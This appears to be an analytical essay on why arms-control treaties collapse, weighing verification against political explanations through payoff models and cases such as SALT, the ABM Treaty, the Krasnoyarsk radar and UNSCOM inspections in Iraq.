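A government can also sign a treaty in good faith, comply for years, and then find that the treaty no longer benefits it. Its benefit *b* is what it gains from the other side's restraint minus what it gives up through its own. Suppose it gains 1.5 a year and gives up 0.5, so b = 1. Then a third country, which the treaty doesn't cover, begins a large build-up. The government now badly needs the weapons it has forgone, so what it gives up rises to 2. Its benefit falls to −0.5, although its treaty partner has done nothing wrong and the inspections work as well as before.

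With δ at 0.9, staying in the treaty for good would lower this government's payoff by a total of 5, while waiting out six months' notice would lower it by only 0.25. The government might still prefer to cheat in secret for a while, because that would keep the other side within the limits. But if inspectors are sure to catch it almost at once, it gains next to nothing by cheating and does better to leave openly. Better inspection could therefore lead a government that would have cheated to give notice instead, which warns the other party but still ends the treaty.

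The rise of China as a third major nuclear power is a current example. Trachtenberg stresses that the United States now faces both Russia and China, and that what deters one may not deter the other. The United States may then consider a cap agreed only with Russia too low, even if Russia keeps to it. New weapons can have a similar effect. In Averch's example, a state gives up forces that it expects new weapons to make unnecessary. If the new weapons perform worse than expected, the old ones become valuable again.

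The benefit of arms control can shrink even when no state builds new weapons. Alex Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that governments value arms control mainly as a way to avoid the burdens of competition, above all the risk of war. The Cuban missile crisis made that risk vivid to Cold War leaders. Weisiger sees no comparable shock since relations among today's great powers worsened, and he expects the danger to seem more remote with each year that passes without nuclear use. A rival can also make a deal less attractive by demanding concessions on another issue. American officials, for instance, would not want to help Russia win in Ukraine in exchange for arms control. Weisiger concludes that both sides must be open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one.

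### How political upheaval can produce agreements

A change of government can make a treaty possible as well as ruin one. Vaynman develops this idea in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). The book catalogues about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Its broad definition covers bilateral and multilateral agreements, including the NPT and terms imposed on a loser, such as Versailles.

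Vaynman's explanation centres on domestic political volatility, meaning changes inside a country that might alter its foreign policy. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest would qualify. Such changes make other governments less sure of what they thought they knew about that country. Vaynman finds that, on average, this uncertainty makes agreements more likely, and that it does so in two ways:

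- **Hedging.** Two states that expected each other to show restraint had no need of a formal treaty. Once they become less sure, they write one, with light monitoring such as an exchange of reports.
- **Risking.** Two states that expected each other to cheat saw no point in a treaty. Once they think the other side might comply, they take a chance on one, but only with intrusive monitoring.

An invented example shows the logic. Suppose an agreement is worth 2 to a government if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the government loses 3 without monitoring but only 1 with intrusive monitoring, which lets it react in time. The monitoring itself costs 0.4, mostly because foreign inspectors may learn military secrets. The average result then depends on how likely the rival is to cheat:

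| Chance that the rival cheats | Restraint without monitoring | Agreement with intrusive monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 50 per cent | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 90 per cent | −2.5 | −1.1 |

If the government sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival will cheat, it does best with an informal understanding. At 90 per cent, it does best with no agreement. It wants a treaty with inspectors only when its estimate is in the middle. A government that was almost sure its rival would cheat can therefore come to want a treaty by becoming less certain, even if it still does not trust the rival.

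The book opens with the INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987. On 10 September that year, Reagan's senior advisers met in Miami to settle the American position, mainly how much verification to demand. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman infers that these troubles made Soviet leaders wonder whether Reagan had become more serious about restraint, and thinks the doubts on both sides probably helped to produce the treaty. Vaynman's account of the American side rests on interviews with two of Reagan's senior officials. The evidence for the Soviet doubts is thinner, since it comes from memos about Reagan's troubles.

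Vaynman's argument also bears on why some inspected treaties were short-lived. If suspicious governments are the ones that insist on intrusive inspection, the best-inspected treaties may have had the worst prospects from the start, and their short lives would not show that inspection had failed. But the argument is about how agreements begin and does not establish how long they last. Either side could later become convinced that the other is an enemy after all, ending the uncertainty that made the treaty possible.

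### Telling the two views apart

The political view can easily fit any outcome, because its proponents can infer from a treaty's survival that the parties valued it and from its end that they had stopped. The view is worth testing only if its proponents specify in advance what would count against it.

The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* treats detection and response separately in four cases: Versailles, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. The institute asks whether the violator had accepted the agreement willingly, whether weak verification gave it something to exploit, and whether the governments that had to respond disagreed among themselves. But all four cases are violations, and without treaties that states kept for comparison, the study cannot show what makes states comply.

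Official explanations are weak evidence too. Krass warned that it had never been clear how far governments' complaints about verification reflected a real wish for enforceable agreements. They could also be a convenient way to block limits that a government did not want. What governments knew and did, and in what order, is a better guide:

| What to look for | If poor verification ended the treaty | If politics and power ended it |
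|---|---|---|
| What governments knew | They seriously doubted whether the other side was complying | They had good evidence, of compliance or of cheating |
| Order of events | Monitoring fell short first, and the parties lost confidence afterwards | Relations, leaders or rivals changed first, and inspections stopped afterwards |
| After proof of a violation | The others responded and the violator came back within the limits | The others did little, or the violator complied only after a change of government |
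| An offer of better inspection | It eased the dispute | The dissatisfied state refused it or left anyway |
| How the treaty ended | One party discovered long-hidden cheating | One party gave notice, suspended the treaty or let it expire |

The three political arguments also imply different histories. If weak enforcement is to blame, a known violator should stay in the treaty and face little penalty. If Gray and Dodge are right about hostile states, violations should begin early, before anything else has changed. If the treaty lost its value, a state should comply for years and then leave soon after a datable event, such as a rival's build-up or an election.

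Two findings would count heavily against the political view as a whole. The first would be that the expectation of being caught by inspectors kept two hostile governments within limits they had reason to break. The second would be that a government left a treaty because it could not check its rival, even though it still wanted the limit. A withdrawal in response to a proven violation is harder to classify, because the monitoring worked but the injured party responded by ending the treaty.

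## The view that inspection reveals too much

A state may turn inspectors away because it is cheating, or because they would see things that have nothing to do with the treaty. A team that checks a base for banned missiles also learns how the host guards the base and what else it keeps there. In 1951 the CIA studied what would happen if the two superpowers inspected each other's forces. It concluded that the more thorough the inspection, the harder it would be for the Soviet Union to hide weapons, but "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the **transparency–security trade-off** and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

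Coe and Vaynman start by asking why arms control is so rare, given that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome that an arms race would produce and save the money. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they rarely do, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask what makes inspection so damaging to the state that allows it.

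### A bargain between two states

Their model has a monitoring state and an arming state, which divide some disputed interests between them in each period. The monitoring state either offers a division or takes a costly action, which can represent war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The arming state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides whether to spend money on new weapons. The effort may fail in any period, but the state can try again. Once it succeeds, both states know, and the arming state can demand better terms from then on. Until then, the monitoring state may detect the effort, and is more likely to if the arming state is open, but it never gets a false alarm.

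Without a deal, the arming state builds weapons and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix that it stays closed because openness would help the other side in a conflict. It isn't trying to hide the build-up, which the other side fully expects.

In a deal, the monitoring state offers better terms and the arming state stops building. Both save the cost of weapons and conflict, and this saving can reward the arming state for its restraint. In slightly shortened notation, a deal without inspectors is possible if

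**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k**

Here δ is again the weight on the next period, λ is the chance that one period's effort produces the weapons, and τ is the chance of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total saving from the deal, G is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapons than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward the cheater expects to lose, either because the weapons appear or because the other side detects the work, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

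With invented values of δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, G = 6 and S = 1, the right side is 0.44 and the left side is 0.09 + 0.81τ, so the deal needs a detection rate, τ, of at least 43 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is higher for a state that could finish the weapons quickly, such as one already skilled in nuclear technology.

Inspection also has an upper limit, called the security requirement. If inspectors learn too much, the monitoring state may do better by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit what it has learned, than by keeping the deal. The monitoring state can't credibly promise to ignore the information, so the arming state refuses to be that open.

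Coe and Vaynman draw three corollaries:

1. If a state's own intelligence is good enough to deter cheating, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors.
2. If inspection reveals nothing that would help in a conflict, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring never has to be perfect.
3. If a state's own intelligence is not good enough and inspection does reveal secrets, a deal is possible only if some level of inspection is both thorough enough to deter cheating and safe enough for the inspected state.

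### What the "always" depends on

The corollary about harmless inspection is the best theoretical support for the claim that AI verification could make agreements self-enforcing. Suppose a state could quickly build a decisive weapon, and its rival could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the rival would see the work begin and respond as it would have without a deal. Neither side would lose any military advantage by making the deal, and both would save money as long as it held. An inspector that caught cheating and leaked nothing, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope AI could be, would seem to be all the two sides need.

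But the proof assumes that periods are very short, so that one period's effort has little chance of success. If λ is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, the right side of the inequality rises to 2.6. With perfect detection the left side is only 0.9, so the deal fails. Detection and response therefore have to be fast compared with the weapon's development. The agreement is not self-enforcing if inspectors are certain to find a secret programme, but only after a year in which it has an even chance of succeeding.

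The model also leaves out much of the politics that other strategists emphasise. The monitoring state always punishes the cheating it detects, so Iklé's problem of detection without a response does not arise. Each side knows exactly what the other would gain from arming or fighting. The appendix extends the model to two states that both arm and inspect, with similar results, but no third country starts a build-up.

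The model's main limitation is that its payoffs never change. A deal worth keeping in the first period is worth keeping in every later one, so the model can explain why states do or don't make a deal, but not why a treaty works for fifteen years and then ends.

### The cost of being inspected

The trade-off can enter the compliance condition as a yearly security cost, *s*, which the state bears as long as it admits inspectors. The yearly benefit of the treaty falls from b to b − s, and the condition becomes

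**g ≤ δ·p·r·(b − s)/(1 − δ)**

This is a simplification, since Coe and Vaynman's security cost comes from the rival's temptation to exploit what it learns. It does show why better inspection can defeat itself. Let δ = 0.9, g = 3, r = 1 and b = 1, as before. The state complies only if the expected loss from cheating is at least 3:

| Inspection | Chance of detection, p | s if few secrets are nearby | Expected loss | s if many secrets are nearby | Expected loss |
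|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, satellites only | 0.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| A few declared sites | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.05 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Most military sites | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5.04 | 0.8 | 1.44 |
| Anywhere, at any time | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.2 | below zero |

When few secrets are nearby, any of the three inspection regimes deters cheating, though the most intrusive regime deters it less well than the second most intrusive. When many secrets are nearby, none of the regimes works. In the bottom right-hand case, inspectors would catch every violation, but the treaty does the state more harm than good, so the state is better off leaving.

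The harm to security, *s*, can also change after a treaty begins. Suppose a state admits inspectors to a few sites when *s* is 0.1, and relations then turn hostile or the state moves a new weapon into an inspected base. If *s* rises to 0.5, the expected loss falls from 4.05 to 2.25 and cheating becomes worthwhile. Only secrets that inspectors have yet to learn count in this calculation and give the state a reason to leave, because leaving can't recover what they already know.

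### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of the great powers' large warships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. American officials thought such ships "easy to count and difficult to hide". The British Admiralty accepted that espionage would miss small excesses in tonnage but expected it to catch large ones. The understated tonnage of the *Bismarck* later showed that the Admiralty had been too confident, but nobody could have hidden an extra battleship.

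The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed on none. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained civilians, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Intelligence services could not reliably tell permitted activity from preparation for war, but inspectors could have helped. Coe and Vaynman point out that British and French officials thought the Allied inspectors in Germany after 1919 could tell whether Germany was complying, although, as Noel-Baker complained, the Allies later failed to act on violations.

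Britain resisted such inspection for itself. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised under the Locarno treaty to help defend France, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw how little Britain had. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

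This is strong evidence, because much of it comes from internal papers in which officials had no need to invent a respectable excuse. Coe and Vaynman also found little support in the records for a rival explanation, that governments chose to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. The trade-off therefore explains well which weapons the powers limited, but not why the naval limits ended. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman attribute that to political changes in Germany and Japan. By their account, the ships had been easy to monitor throughout.

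### Why Iraq obstructed its inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It kept economic sanctions in place and sent inspectors from a new body, UNSCOM, and from the IAEA. Iraq secretly destroyed its stocks that year, along with many of the records that could have proved it. It went on blocking and misleading the inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that no longer existed.

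Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspections to protect Saddam Hussein's life and hold on power. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, so it could not verify disarmament without very intrusive inspection. But the United States was also trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the security service that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. Iraq obstructed inspections almost entirely at such sites, and on captured recordings his officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the refusals as proof of hidden weapons.

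*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that also draws on the recordings, puts more weight on the sanctions. It argues that Saddam stopped cooperating because he came to believe that no amount of compliance would end them. As early as August 1991 he complained that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. Iraq ended its cooperation in August 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes.

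Iraq's own bureaucracy made matters worse. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a leadership that expected to be punished whether it revealed its past programmes or denied them, and that struggled to control its subordinates. Some officials were afraid to disclose anything, even with permission, in case it angered Saddam.

In the compliance condition, permanent sanctions push the benefit *b* towards zero, while inspectors who might help a coup raise the security cost *s*. Both reduce *b* − *s*, so the two explanations are compatible. The sites Iraq chose to block support Coe and Vaynman's explanation. The sanctions explanation better accounts for why Iraq lied about old weapons programmes in the early 1990s and why it finally gave up on inspections. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts that demands threatening the regime also mattered, especially after 1998.

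Coe and Vaynman's further claim, that the war would not have happened without the trade-off, is doubtful. Iraq readmitted inspectors in late 2002, and their leader, Hans Blix, remembered an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence for them. The United States invaded anyway. George W. Bush had reportedly told senators in March 2002 that "we're taking him out". Even if inspectors who leaked nothing could have made Saddam safer from a coup, they could not have persuaded the United States to accept his survival.

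### Technologies with civilian twins

Inspecting some weapons reveals much more than inspecting others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) trace the difference to how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and to its integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use it. A treaty needs closer inspection when the uses look alike, and that inspection exposes many other military and commercial secrets when the technology is widely used.

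Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapons technologies on both features, some of them in more than one period, and compared the ratings with the history of arms control:

| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: several treaties, with and without inspectors | Warships, aircraft, artillery: limits that rely on intelligence or restricted inspection |
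| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear and chemical technology: treaties with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Nuclear technology falls outside it, despite having obvious civilian uses. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants usually stand apart from other industries and military bases, so a visitor learns little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West Germany negotiated over NPT inspections in 1967, its officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal commercial nuclear technology, but they did not mention any wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

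The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons are the most telling case. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could find no good way to prove it was harmless. A Reagan administration report of 1984 said that the disclosures needed for verification could "create an unacceptable risk". Another round of talks failed between 1987 and 1989, while the same two governments signed the INF Treaty and began its extensive inspections. Hostility alone therefore can't explain the failure. But the two governments may have wanted anti-satellite weapons more than they wanted intermediate-range missiles.

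The ratings are less conclusive than they look in the table. Vaynman and Volpe made them knowing which treaties existed, and only five technologies fall in the dead zone. One of these, biotechnology, has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. They count it as support for their argument because the treaty has no effective means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme while a member. That is reasonable, but it means that states sometimes sign agreements they cannot check. The trade-off predicts which limits states will be able to verify better than it predicts which treaties they will sign.

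Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone as well. Inspectors would probably need access to a system's inner workings to tell whether its purpose was military, and states will use similar systems throughout their armed forces and industries. They suggest limiting what states do with AI, since others can observe the effects of an action without inspecting the technology. But nobody can respond until the damage is done. Their prediction is about treaties that limit AI, and it does not rule out using AI to inspect something else.

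### Ways to reveal less

The most direct remedy is a monitor that belongs to neither side, goes wherever it needs to, and reports only whether the state is complying. In principle, this removes the trade-off. But Coe and Vaynman argue that the inspecting state may suspect the monitor of covering up violations, and the inspected state may fear that its enemy has placed spies inside the monitor. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, and Saddam had good reason to think that the United States had penetrated it. A monitor that reports only whether a state is complying also leaves other governments with little evidence to show their allies or voters when it finds a violation.

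Better satellites and sensors can make inspectors unnecessary, as they did for SALT I. The host's secrets are then safer because no inspectors enter its facilities, although sharper satellite images also show more than the treaty requires. States can also narrow the inspections themselves, as the INF negotiators did when they abandoned "anytime, anywhere" visits in favour of more limited access and the factory scanner.

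Partial inspection can be enough. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack, and that Iran might have refused any deal that included it. The political science blog Duck of Minerva adds that inspectors help even if they do not see everything, because they close off the cheapest places to build a weapon and force a cheater to use more expensive ones. In the compliance condition, this lowers the gain from cheating, *g*, without raising the chance of detection.

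None of these remedies helps if a government no longer wants the limits. A state driven out of a treaty by the security risks of inspection should behave differently from one whose interests have changed. It should object to particular visits or sites before the wider relationship breaks down, and its objections should fade when inspectors accept narrower access. If a state also rejects the weapons limits, or leaves a treaty that no longer has inspectors, the security risks of inspection are probably not the reason.

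## SALT and the ABM Treaty: did weak inspection end them?

None of the three agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in the SALT talks let either side send inspectors. SALT I's limits on offensive missiles expired in 1977, SALT II never came into force, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. If treaties fail because governments cannot adequately check each other's compliance, evidence of that should be easy to find in these three cases.

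### Limits that a satellite could check

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on both sides' missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check it. The Soviet Union refused to admit them, and Coe and Vaynman found that American officials privately did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. By the time the SALT talks opened in 1969, photographic satellites could do some of the checking without inspectors. They could reliably count silos but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine launch tubes. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making a deal possible where the freeze had failed. Their account explains well why the limits applied to launchers, but the Soviet Union also had another reason to refuse the freeze in 1964, since it would have been left with fewer missiles and bombers than the United States.

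SALT I limited offensive missiles through a five-year Interim Agreement. According to the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), neither side could start building silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The United States could have at most 710 submarine launch tubes and the Soviet Union 950. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification or impede them through deliberate concealment. Neither had to change how it already built and assembled weapons, so each could continue any work it had always done under a roof.

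These rules let either side modernise its missiles, including by replacing a missile that carried one warhead with one that carried several, each aimed at a different target. A thousand silos might hold 1,000 warheads or 10,000 and look the same from orbit. By November 1978 the United States had put multiple warheads on the missiles in 550 of its 1,054 silos and 496 of its 656 submarine tubes.

Poor verification only partly explains this gap. In 1970 each government proposed a ban on multiple warheads in a form the other was likely to reject. The American version required on-site inspection, and the Soviet version allowed testing to continue. The United States was ahead in the technology and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, concentrated on installing multiple warheads on its missiles.

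The agreement's other well-known gap was in its wording. Both sides agreed not to enlarge a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent, which the Americans expected would keep out much bigger missiles. But the two sides could not agree on how to define a "heavy" missile, so the American delegation announced its own definition, which did not bind Moscow. The Soviet Union then fitted its new SS-19 missile into slightly enlarged silos built for the much smaller SS-11. In *Principal Findings* (1979), a report on how well American intelligence could monitor SALT II, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence complained that this had got around the safeguards the United States thought it had obtained. American intelligence had failed to foresee the missile, but inspectors at the silos could not have closed the gap, because the agreement did not forbid what the Soviet Union did.

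### Counting warheads by watching tests

SALT II dealt with both gaps. It capped the growth of a silo's volume at 32 per cent, the increase produced by making the silo 15 per cent wider at the same depth (1.15 squared is about 1.32). The old rule would have allowed about 52 per cent if applied to both diameter and depth.

Satellites, radars and listening posts can follow a missile test but cannot see inside a nose cone, so the negotiators based the rules for multiple warheads on tests. The treaty, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, counted launchers by type. Once a side had tested a missile with multiple warheads, every launcher of the type developed for that missile counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, whatever it held. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of land-based missile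 with more warheads than that type had already carried in a test. A manoeuvre for releasing a warhead counted even if nothing was released, which stopped either side from rehearsing with empty slots.

The parties also declared how many weapons they had when they signed the treaty on 18 June 1979:

| | United States | Soviet Union | SALT II limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 | 2,400, falling to 2,250 |
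| Launchers for multiple-warhead missiles | 1,046 | 752 | 1,200 |
| Of these, on land | 550 | 608 | 820 |

To get down to 2,250 launchers and bombers by the end of 1981, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap 254 and the United States 33. The limits on multiple warheads were much looser, since both sides were below them and could keep building. The treaty allowed each side 820 land-based launchers for these missiles, with up to ten warheads per missile, so those missiles alone could have carried 8,200 warheads.

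The Senate committee judged that American intelligence could monitor most of SALT II's numerical limits with high or fairly high confidence. It had less confidence about limits on weapon quality, and low confidence about a few provisions. It also concluded that the treaty would make Soviet forces easier to monitor, because without it Moscow would be free to conceal anything. A senator who worried mainly about poor monitoring therefore had some reason to vote for the treaty.

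### The Standing Consultative Commission

When one side saw something suspicious, it could raise the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the ABM Treaty created and the SALT agreements also used. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. They discussed ambiguous activities and wrote the procedures for dismantling surplus weapons, and they could also volunteer information.

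By September 1979 the commission had held fifteen sessions, all in private. In the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, said that neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. He thought this had made the exchanges more candid but accepted that it conflicted with the American preference for openness.

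The commission had some success. When the Soviet Union began to conceal more of its activities in the 1970s, the United States pressed the matter there and, according to the Senate committee, stopped the concealment from expanding, though the committee expected nearly all the existing concealment to continue. The commission had no power to decide who was right, and photographs could leave real doubt about what an unfinished underground structure was for. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) listed among the alleged Soviet breaches some new silos that Moscow said were launch-control posts.

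### Coded signals and lost listening posts

The hardest dispute over SALT II concerned telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. The United States recorded these signals at listening posts to work out the missile's characteristics. A Soviet test used about 50 channels, according to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a press report in the CIA's files. The Soviet Union stopped encrypting the signals after the United States complained, but then started again.

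The treaty allowed encryption except when it impeded verification, but a listener who cannot read a channel cannot easily prove that it carried relevant information.

Early in 1979 the United States also lost two listening posts in northern Iran to the revolution there. Time's *Spies in the Sky* explained that the posts had helped measure the length, diameter and launch weight of Soviet missiles. SALT II allowed each side only one new type of intercontinental missile, and an existing type counted as new if certain characteristics changed by more than 5 per cent. A measurement error of a few per cent could therefore change whether a missile was judged legal.

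CIA director Stansfield Turner reportedly told senators that replacing what the posts had supplied would take five years. Defence secretary Harold Brown said that the United States could regain the ability to verify the treaty adequately in about a year, according to press coverage that the CIA also kept. Brown argued that the Soviet Union would itself need several years of tests to develop an illegal missile, so the United States did not have to recover everything at once. But "the Senate is not going to buy an unverifiable treaty," one senator said in The Press (1979), a New Zealand newspaper.

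### Why the Senate never voted

On 3 January 1980 President Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on SALT II. The only reason the White House (1980) gave was the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan a few days earlier, and it said Carter still thought ratification was in the national interest.

The treaty may already have been in trouble before the invasion. Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the talks and opposed the result, recalled in *Edward L. Rowny* that it had about 55 of the 67 votes it needed and had been "dead in the water" for months. Supporters disagreed, and a report from that week in the CIA's files says people argued over the treaty's future partly because they disagreed about whether it had been moribund before the invasion.

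By Rowny's count, Carter was twelve votes short. Verification worried some of the senators he needed, and the doubts about Iran came months before the invasion of Afghanistan, as we would expect if poor monitoring sank the treaty. But other objections were at least as prominent. When 19 senators wrote to Carter in December, his reply, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (1979), acknowledged their concerns about the treaty's terms and the shift in the military balance. Better listening posts would not have changed either. Most likely, verification doubts lost SALT II some votes, a wider distrust of the Soviet Union lost it more, and the invasion removed any chance of winning them back in 1980.

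### Limits without a treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union observed SALT II's main numerical limits without inspectors or any legal obligation to do so. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but as president he said that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he ordered the dismantling of a missile submarine so that a new one would not take the country over the limit of 1,200 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. Both governments kept to the main limits into 1986, although the treaty would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if the Senate had approved it.

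Reagan announced in May 1986 that the United States would base its future forces on the Soviet threat rather than the SALT limits. That November, it equipped one more bomber with cruise missiles, which put it over SALT II's combined limit of 1,320 on multiple-warhead missile launchers and bombers with cruise missiles.

The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of illegally encrypting telemetry and of testing a second new missile, the SS-25, when SALT II allowed only one. Moscow replied that the SS-25 was a modernised version of an older missile, the SS-13. Whether the SS-25 counted as new depended partly on whether the weight it could carry differed from the SS-13's by more than 5 per cent.

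This dispute is the best evidence in the SALT record that weak verification did damage. Readable telemetry from both missiles might have helped the two sides settle the question, or at least narrow it. But Reagan believed that American intelligence had caught the Soviet Union cheating, so fear of undetected cheating was not why he abandoned the limits. He had also disliked the treaty before any of these violations came up. Better data could have made his case weaker or stronger, depending on what the SS-25 really was.

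### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty was meant to prevent either country from building a nationwide defence against missiles. Such a defence would need very large radars, which take years to build, so a limit on radars gave each side advance notice if the other was preparing a nationwide defence. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward.

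In 1983 American intelligence discovered a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. It was 30 storeys high and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space.

The Soviet Union seems to have chosen Krasnoyarsk for the radar to save money. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on an account by two Soviet arms-control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. A legal site in the far north, such as Noril'sk, had a harsh climate and no infrastructure to support construction. Krasnoyarsk was cheaper, and the defence minister and the General Staff chose it, using space tracking as a cover story. The two experts wrote that nobody at the time imagined the choice would cause such serious political trouble. The planners can hardly have hoped to hide a building of that size from satellites.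 In terms of the compliance condition, they accepted a high chance of detection, *p*, and underestimated the response, *r*.

Soviet officials knew they were in the wrong. One Soviet arms-control official conceded in a reference note that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inward (Katayev 1986). But in public, Moscow countered with accusations about American radars in Greenland and England. It stopped work on the radar in October 1987 and the next year offered to dismantle it if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*).

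The Reagan administration declared the radar a violation within two years of finding it but struggled to decide what to do next. In July 1988 the national security adviser, Colin Powell, sent Reagan a paper on whether to declare a "material breach" and so claim the right to suspend the treaty. The paper, attached to *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, shows that the advisers were split. No agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty, and some feared that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak. The administration faced Iklé's problem, since it had good evidence but no obvious use for it.

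The administration did have one penalty available, which was to refuse to sign any new strategic arms treaty until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar, including the foundations of its buildings (*Editorial Note*, Office of the Historian). In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed without conditions. The following month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar, which he compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids, was an open violation (*Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, Los Angeles Times). Demolition began in May 1990 in an effort to clear the way for the START treaty (*Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, Los Angeles Times, 1990).

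Dodge attributes the radar's demolition almost entirely to political change in Moscow rather than American pressure. Krepon's account suggests that the two worked together, because Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons (START) and the radar stood in its way. Krepon's explanation fits the details better. A new leader with no interest in START would have had little reason to demolish an expensive radar, and earlier Soviet leaders had ignored the same American complaints. The pressure was also selective, since Reagan signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 while the radar was still standing.

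Krasnoyarsk therefore does not support the idea that weak inspection ended the ABM Treaty. Satellites found the violation, and the treaty remained in force for more than a decade afterward. The case is less reassuring about other violations, because few are as large and even here six years passed between discovery and admission.

### The withdrawal of 2002

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. His administration wanted to build a limited defence, mainly against missiles from North Korea and, in future, Iran. The treaty banned any defence of the whole country, however small, so it ruled out this plan even if Russia complied fully.

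Relations with Moscow were unusually good. Bush had said in May 2001 that "today's Russia is not our enemy", and in May 2002 the two countries agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. Hostility therefore explains the withdrawal no better than cheating does. The treaty had lost its value to the United States because of changes outside it. Going without a national missile defence had become riskier, while a friendlier Russia made the limits on Russian defences seem less important.

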